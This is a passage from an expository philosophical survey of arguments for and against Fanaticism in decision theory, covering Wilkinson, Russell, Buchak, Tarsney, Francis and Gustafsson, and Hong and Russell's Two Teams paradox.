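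Suppose, then, that Fanaticism is false, so that some long shot is not better than a safe option however large its prize. Let the uncertain background be what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know even less than about ancient Egypt. If we are uncertain enough about the valley and the prize is large enough, the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option and is therefore better. But if research revealed exactly what happened there, Background Independence would imply that the long shot was not better, whatever the findings. Someone who rejects Fanaticism would have to prefer the long shot now while knowing that full information would remove the preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than Fanaticism.

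Russell identifies the principle behind this judgment as Negative Reflection. The argument then rests on Stochastic Dominance, Negative Reflection, Background Independence and Compensation. Compensation must also guarantee that a gain in one part of the world can always be cancelled by making another part bad enough. These premises imply Fanaticism, but the first two imply that Fanaticism is false, as the case of the two St. Petersburg tickets showed, so the premises are jointly inconsistent. Wilkinson's complaint also applies to fanatics, since Lin would stop preferring the ticket that pays double after learning its result.

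In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson concedes that full Separability fails but rejects restricting it to cases with finitely many outcomes. Under that restriction, our choices could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St. Petersburg game. Even if we knew that the value of everything in ancient Egypt lay between 0 and 1,000, there would be infinitely many possible values in that range.

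Wilkinson instead restricts Separability to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of both options. This excludes the lotteries W, X and Y, which all depend on the same coin flips. It also excludes the galaxy in Beckstead and Thomas's argument but allows the one in Tarsney's theorem. The restricted principle and Stochastic Dominance therefore together imply Fanaticism, and Reflection is not needed. As far as Wilkinson can tell, these principles are consistent.

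Russell's question about why anyone would accept the restricted principle without the full one comes up again here. Wilkinson offers a weaker principle related to Reflection. Suppose that every answer to a question leaves us with the same pair of options, except that all their outcomes are better or worse by some fixed amount. If one option is better given each answer, then it is better overall. This principle applies to learning about the Indus Valley, which only shifts the outcomes in this way. It avoids the contradiction because it doesn't apply to learning how a St. Petersburg ticket turned out, which replaces a gamble with a fixed prize.

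This improves on the original argument because it gives a reason for the restriction beyond the need to avoid inconsistency. But it assumes that only differences in value matter when comparing options. Someone who thinks that value or utility levels off as the total rises will deny this, since moving both options closer to the ceiling changes how much a given gain is worth. The reply also doesn't answer Russell's argument for Positive Reflection, the principle that basing a choice on more information should not make it worse. And the restricted principle proves much more than Fanaticism, since, as Wilkinson points out, combining it with Stochastic Dominance yields almost every verdict of expected value theory. It therefore leaves hardly any room for even moderate caution about ordinary risks.

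### Two forms of bounded utility

An opponent of Fanaticism who accepts Reflection and bounded utility still has to decide how near and distant lives combine. Russell describes two options.

One option is to give each part of the world its own bounded utility and add the two together. This keeps full Separability, because the distant part contributes the same expected utility to both options, but it violates Compensation. Suppose that n lives in either part contribute n/(1 + n), which never reaches 1. With nine lives in each part, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the nine nearby lives disappear, utility falls by 0.9, and extra distant lives can add back less than 0.1, however many there are. Location also matters, since putting all eighteen lives in one part gives a total of only about 0.95. Russell calls it mysterious that a part of the universe could run out of room for more value.

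The other way is to add up the lives first and then apply a bounded function to the total. This keeps Compensation, because distant lives can replace nearby ones, but it gives up Background Independence. Suppose that a total of t lives has utility t/(1 + t), and compare one life for sure with a 20% chance of 100 lives:

| Distant lives | Utility added by the sure life | Expected utility added by the gamble |
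|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | about 0.198 |
| 1,000 | about 0.000001 | about 0.000018 |

The sure life is better if the rest of the universe is empty, but the gamble is better if 1,000 people live elsewhere. The ranking reverses once there are four distant lives. If no one else exists, the first life provides half of the available utility. When many people already exist, the utility curve is almost straight over a range of a hundred lives, so the gamble is better because its expected number of lives is higher. Russell thinks this dependence on distant lives is even stranger than the kind Beckstead and Thomas described, because it remains when we know exactly what is happening far away.

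Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which this kind of dependence encourages long shots. The people of a utopia have good evidence that their history was just as happy, but they cannot rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a terrible past. They must choose between two options. One gives a modest benefit to everyone alive if the accepted history is true, and the other gives a similar benefit to a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the accepted history is true, the world's value is already close to the ceiling, so the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. The second option can therefore rank higher, although it almost certainly helps nobody. Someone who adopted a ceiling to avoid acting on tiny probabilities would then have to act on one.

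### Unhappy lives and Negative Fanaticism

Russell shows that a different utility function keeps both Compensation and Background Independence if there are only happy lives. Let n happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ, which rises from −1 towards 0 as n increases. Adding k distant lives multiplies the expected utility of every prospect by the same positive number, 2⁻ᵏ, so their ranking stays the same. The function is bounded, so Fanaticism is false.

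It is also extremely risk-averse. One sure life has utility −1/2, and an even chance of any number of lives has an expected utility slightly below that, so one sure life is better than a coin flip for a trillion lives.

The main problem arises with unhappy lives, which we can count as negative numbers. Under this function, one happy life for sure is better than an even chance of zero or two. Background Independence lets us subtract one life from every outcome, so zero must also be better than an even chance of one unhappy life or one happy life. We can repeat this step indefinitely, so the curve must keep bending downwards as the number of unhappy lives grows, and utility has no lower bound. One unhappy life has utility −2, and ten have utility −1,024. A 1-in-1,000 risk of ten unhappy lives, with none otherwise, has an expected utility of about −2.02, so it is worse than one unhappy life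 for certain. Larger numbers of unhappy lives have the same effect at smaller probabilities, which is Negative Fanaticism.

It also leads to improper prospects. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and n unhappy lives result if this takes n flips. On average, this produces only two unhappy lives. But each possible result contributes −1 to the expected utility, so the gamble is worse than the certainty of any number of unhappy lives.

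Russell proves that this problem is general. Given that betterness is transitive, at least one of Fanaticism and Negative Fanaticism follows from Background Independence, Compensation in both directions, the first ingredient of Stochastic Dominance (that stochastically equivalent prospects are equally good) and two further premises:

- **The Sure Thing Principle:** if two prospects are equally good given that an event fails to happen, their overall ranking follows their ranking given that it happens.
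- **Simple Comparability:** an even chance of a good outcome or a bad one is better than the neutral outcome, worse than it, or equally good.

The proof assumes that Negative Fanaticism is false and derives Fanaticism. If small risks of ever greater losses stop getting worse at some point, then some loss is so bad that an even chance of another loss, however great, is never worse. Adding a distant good that exactly cancels the first loss shows that some gain is so large that an even chance of it makes up for an even chance of any loss. So for a large enough gain g, an even chance of gaining or losing g is at least as good as nothing. Adding g to every outcome then shows that an even chance of 2g is at least as good as g for sure.

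We can then replace the gain in the original coin flip with that gamble. This gives a one-in-four chance of 2g, a one-in-two chance of losing g, and a one-in-four chance of nothing, which is still at least as good as nothing for sure. By the Sure Thing Principle, we can drop the case in which nothing happens, leaving a one-in-three chance of 2g and a two-in-three chance of losing g. Adding g again shows that a one-in-three chance of 3g is at least as good as g for sure. Repeating these steps gives a one-in-four chance of 4g, a one-in-five chance of 5g, and so on, down to probabilities as small as we like.

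This argument uses only the finite Sure Thing Principle, so it avoids the inconsistency in the Indology argument. Anyone who rejects both kinds of fanaticism must also reject one of this argument's premises. Adding separate bounded utilities for near and far violates Compensation, and applying a bounded function to the total violates Background Independence. Theories that discount small probabilities or weight outcomes by attitude to risk violate the Sure Thing Principle, and Tarsney's own decision theory violates Simple Comparability.

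## Discounting small probabilities, weighting risk and leaving options unranked

Russell says much less about probability discounting and risk weighting than about bounded utility. He objects to the first two mainly because they violate the Sure Thing Principle. Someone who violates that principle can foresee regret, or pay to avoid information, even when a question has only two possible answers, whereas Lin ran into trouble only because a question had infinitely many.

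### Discounting and tie-breakers

Russell considers two prospects that have the same outcome unless some event E happens. If E happens, the second is sure to turn out better, but E is so improbable that a discounter treats its probability as zero. The discounter must then rank the prospects as equally good. This ranking violates the Sure Thing Principle. Since the prospects are equally good if E doesn't happen, their overall ranking should match their ranking given E, which puts the second higher.

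Hong and Russell describe a related problem. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance counts as zero, and a million people each hold a ticket in a lottery for one cake. No ticket is worth anything to its holder, so the lottery seems no better overall than giving nobody anything, even though someone is certain to get a cake.

Bradley Monton, who defends discounting, replies to such worries about dominance that the discounter can use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version in which small probabilities shrink to infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Both versions make Russell's second prospect better than the first and give each lottery ticket a slight value.

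Tie-breakers don't restore the Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a discounter ignores chances below one in a thousand except to break ties, and E has a 1% chance of happening. If E happens, Safe saves one life and Risky has a 5% chance of saving a hundred. If E doesn't happen, neither saves anyone. Given E, the discounter prefers Risky, since a 5% chance is far above the cut-off and Risky saves five lives on average. Before learning whether E happens, the discounter prefers Safe, which has a 1-in-100 chance of saving someone, while Risky has only a 1-in-2,000 chance, which the discounter ignores because there is no tie to break. A discounter who expected to learn whether E happened would foresee switching to Risky if it did, and would give something up to avoid finding out.

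### Buchak's theory

Buchak's theory, set out in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), starts from the utility of a gamble's worst outcome, which the gambler is sure to do at least as well as. It then adds each possible improvement on that outcome, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least so well. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the gamble's value is:

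u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might instead use r(p) = p², which gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of a quarter.

This much caution makes long shots less attractive without ruling them out. A 1-in-1,000 chance of N units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has a value of N/1,000,000. It is better than n units for sure once N is more than a million times n, whereas an expected utility maximiser would need N to be only more than a thousand times n. If utility has no upper limit, such a prize always exists, and Fanaticism follows. Likewise, someone who values money linearly and squares probabilities would value an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket at only $3. But if the prizes are $4, $16, $64 and so on, the value is 4 + 3 + 3 + …, which grows without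 limit, and Lin's problems return.

Risk weighting also violates the Sure Thing Principle in simple cases. Suppose E has a one-half chance of happening, and compare two gambles whose payoffs are in units of utility:

| Gamble | E fails (1/2) | E holds, good luck (1/4) | E holds, bad luck (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Given E, X has an even chance of 6, so its value is ¼ × 6 = 1.5, which makes it better than Y. If E fails, X and Y are equally good. The Sure Thing Principle therefore implies that X is better overall. But before anyone knows whether E holds, X has a three-in-four chance of at least 1 and a one-in-four chance of 6. Its value is then 9/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 5 = 0.875, so Y is better.

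Someone with these preferences will choose X if she learns that E holds. She knows this in advance, but at that point she prefers to plan on taking Y whether or not E holds. She would therefore give up to 0.125 units to avoid learning whether E holds before she chooses.

Buchak accepts that a risk-averse person can have reason to avoid evidence. True information can lead someone to an option that turns out worse, and a cautious person may give extra weight to that danger. Here, learning that E holds would lead such a person to give up a certain 1 for a gamble that might yield nothing. Buchak also rejects the Sure Thing Principle's way of assessing gambles event by event, because she thinks a reasonable person can care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how badly it could turn out. Y's guarantee is one such feature.

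R. A. Briggs argued in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that such preferences can lead people to adopt a strategy that is sure to do worse than another available to them. If avoiding the information in the example above costs 0.1 units, she pays, takes Y and ends up with 0.9 whatever happens. If she had kept her money and taken Y whatever she learned, she would have ended up with 1. Her loss has the same structure as Lin's, but it requires only three possible states and small payoffs. Buchak's appeal to whole gambles explains why she prefers Y at the start, but it is harder to see how it justifies paying for protection from her own later choice.

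### Tarsney's minimal theory

Tarsney's one rule is that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available alternative stochastically dominates it. Most decision theorists agree that one should not choose a dominated option. Tarsney knows of only one person, the economist Charles Manski, who had previously advocated the claim that every undominated option is permissible.

The rule is so permissive that, on its own, it doesn't even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. Tarsney points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory don't require this either, because they allow any increasing utility function for lives saved. For any two options, the axioms allow a preference for the first exactly when the second does not stochastically dominate it. The axioms also constrain how a person's preferences fit together. Tarsney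 relies on background uncertainty about the rest of the world to get sensible verdicts about ordinary gambles.

Russell interprets the theory as leaving two options incomparable when neither stochastically dominates the other. On this reading, someone who accepts every fanatical gamble makes no mistake, so Russell complains that the theory is half-hearted.

Tarsney intended this result. He thinks most of us don't consider taking the long shot irrational, only that we may decline it. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), he goes further and argues against requiring people to decline it. He shows that such a requirement conflicts with three principles: preferences don't run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome could be made better or worse. If he is right, a firmer rejection of Fanaticism means giving up at least one of these principles. His own theory still won't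 satisfy someone who is sure that the long shot is worse, because it only permits declining it.

### Incomparable outcomes

Tarsney's theory leaves many prospects unranked even if every pair of outcomes is comparable. Fanatics also have reason to leave prospects unranked. Russell cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that, if utilities are unbounded, nobody can explicitly construct a complete ranking of prospects that satisfies an independence axiom similar to the Sure Thing Principle. Such rankings exist only in the sense that the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, guarantees them, so no fanatic could write down a rule that extends expected value theory to every pair of prospects.

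Whether outcomes themselves can be incomparable is a separate question. If they can, this threatens Stochastic Dominance. The hike and the one-person show were an example of opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a version about careers. Someone has no preference between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. An extra dollar doesn't change this.

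| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No Sweetening | lawyer | poet |
| Flipped Sweetening | poet + $1 | lawyer + $1 |

Flipped Sweetening gives the same chances of slightly better outcomes, so it is better by Stochastic Dominance. But however the coin lands, she won't prefer the outcome of Flipped Sweetening to the one she would otherwise have had. Some philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, conclude that she need not prefer Flipped Sweetening, and reject the principle that stochastically equivalent prospects are equally good. Others reject Negative Reflection instead. Russell would again rather reject incomparability.

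Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance without denying incomparability. One argument against it is that an agent should defer to her fully informed self, who is sure not to prefer Flipped Sweetening. They reply that such deference isn't generally safe. Someone offered a prize on heads or the same prize on tails should be indifferent, although her informed self is sure not to be. They also suggest looking at the reasons behind the preferences. The gambles are equally good for fulfilment, since each gives an even chance of being a poet, and Flipped Sweetening is better by a dollar in money.

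Their positive argument concerns whether it matters which outcome goes with which side of a coin. It shouldn't matter for an apple and poison, because an apple is better than poison in every respect and nothing is incomparable. The same is true of an orange and poison. Now consider four gambles with three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | apple | orange | poison |
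| G₂ | poison | orange | apple |
| G₃ | orange | poison | apple |
| G₄ | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping poison with a fruit, so by the Sure Thing Principle the two are equally good. By transitivity, G₁ and G₄ are equally good. Both give poison in state 3, so by the Sure Thing Principle we can ignore that state. In the remaining states, each gamble gives an even chance of an apple or an orange, but the fruits are swapped between states. So it doesn't matter which fruit goes with which state, even if apples and oranges are incomparable. The extra dollar then makes Flipped Sweetening better. Discounters and followers of Buchak can't use this argument, because they reject the Sure Thing Principle.

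Incomparability does cause trouble for the usual definition of stochastic dominance, as Russell shows with an example. Inga wants to write in a coffee shop, and she cares about good coffee and a calm atmosphere, neither of which is better than the other. The Percolator offers both when it is open, but it is often closed, and then she loses most of her writing day.

| Coffee shop | Both | Coffee only | Calm only | Neither |
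|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If getting neither is bad enough, Quixote's is clearly the better choice. But on the threshold definition, the Percolator stochastically dominates Quixote's, because for each outcome in the table it is at least as likely to give a result at least that good. The chance of a result at least as good as "both" is 2/3 at the Percolator and 1/3 at Quixote's. For "coffee only" and for "calm only", the chance is 2/3 at either place. Both places are certain to give a result at least as good as "neither".

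The definition does not reflect that Quixote's is certain to provide coffee or calm, while the Percolator has only a two-in-three chance of doing so. An obvious repair is to let a threshold be a set of outcomes, such as "at least coffee or calm". This works in Inga's case but fails in Lexy's. Lexy cares about love infinitely more than money, and the amount of love in her life will be a random number between 0 and 1 whatever she does. She can pick up a $100 bill or leave it. Any exact amount of love has zero probability, so the money never changes her chance of passing a threshold. The repaired definition therefore implies that leaving the bill is at least as good as taking it.

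Russell's own definition is met if the two prospects' outcomes can be matched up, keeping each prospect's probabilities the same, so that the first never turns out worse. The Percolator fails because its one-third chance of "neither" has to be matched with something better at Quixote's. This definition is equivalent to his two-step version.

The correction matters for the other authors too. Tarsney uses the threshold definition, which is harmless as long as his payoffs are real numbers. Francis and Gustafsson apply it to incomplete preferences, so their official principle gives the wrong answer about Inga. Their verdict on Flipped Sweetening still holds, because it also follows from Russell's definition.

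### Two Teams

Hong and Russell present a paradox that affects nearly all of these theories. They take it seriously partly because physicists think the universe may be infinite, in which case it probably contains infinitely many people.

Hong and Russell begin with a hotel that has infinitely many guests. Its owner can give every guest the same payoff in units of happiness, set by a single St. Petersburg game, or give 2 units to the first guest, 4 to the second, 8 to the third, and so on. Each guest has a higher expected payoff from the game. But whatever the result, only finitely many guests do better than they would with the fixed gifts, while infinitely many do worse. Someone who is risk-averse or discounts small probabilities can deny that the game is better for each guest, so Hong and Russell construct a second case where this reply is unavailable.

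In Two Teams, the guests form a Red Team and a Blue Team, each divided into cohorts. Cohort n of each team has 2 to the power n² members. There are two ways to hand out cakes:

- **One Team Wins:** a coin flip picks a team. A second coin is flipped until it lands heads, and if this takes n flips, everyone in cohort n of the winning team gets a cake.
- **Both Teams Can Win:** the second coin is again flipped until it lands heads. If this takes one flip, nobody gets a cake. If it takes n + 1 flips, everyone in cohort n of both teams gets one.

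A member of cohort n has a chance of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of getting a cake either way, so the options are equally good for each guest. But One Team Wins always hands out more cakes:

| Flips until heads | Cakes if One Team Wins | Cakes if Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Each guest compares equal chances of the same cake, so it makes no difference how they weigh risk or whether their utility has a ceiling. Hong and Russell generalise the case into a theorem that four principles are inconsistent:

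- **Ex Ante Pareto:** if one prospect is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall.
- **Statewise Dominance:** a prospect that is sure to turn out better is better.
- **Stochastic Compensation:** a person who loses a good in one event can be compensated by some good in another event that is at least as probable.
- **Interpersonal Compensation:** for any distribution of goods to a finite group, some distribution to a finite group of other people is better.

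Buchak's theory satisfies Stochastic Compensation, and so does any discounting theory on which a larger chance of a good never counts for less than a smaller chance of it. Their supporters must therefore give up one of the other three principles. Hong and Russell quickly dismiss giving up Statewise Dominance, for the same reason Russell gives when defending it in his solo work.

A discounter could instead give up Stochastic Compensation by ignoring possibilities because they are strange or remote, not just because they are improbable. Some such choice is hard to avoid, since every possibility is improbable when described in enough detail. Suppose the discounter ignores cases where the second coin takes more than n flips. For a member of cohort n, One Team Wins then offers a chance of cake that the discounter counts, and Both Teams Can Win offers none, although the probabilities are equal.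 Hong and Russell add an option that gives everyone a hundred cakes if there are no heads in the first n flips. This option has twice the probability of One Team Wins and a far better prize, but the discounter must say it is worse for that person.

Giving up Interpersonal Compensation affects how we value outcomes. Anyone who thinks that swapping two people's levels of welfare never matters has to accept the principle, because the same goods could always go to other people. One way to reject it is social discounting, which gives each person a bounded utility and a weight, where the weights have a finite sum. This satisfies the other three principles and is one of Russell's ways to keep Separability with bounded utility. But the weights must shrink towards zero, so for any benefit to one person, however small, there is an infinite group for whom the best possible lives would count for less.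 Hong and Russell call this "rather scandalous". The main alternative is that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for everyone, which implies that saving a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer gets muddy shoes.

The other form of bounded utility, which applies a bounded function to the total, doesn't require unequal weights. But in Two Teams it ranks One Team Wins higher because there are more cakes in every state, even though no individual has a better prospect. It therefore violates Ex Ante Pareto. Hong and Russell note that some philosophers might accept this, for instance if they think the overall pattern of good and bad experiences matters and not who has them. But a variant of Two Teams shows that violating Ex Ante Pareto can mean ranking a risk of harm to every person as worse than a larger risk of the same harm to every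 person.
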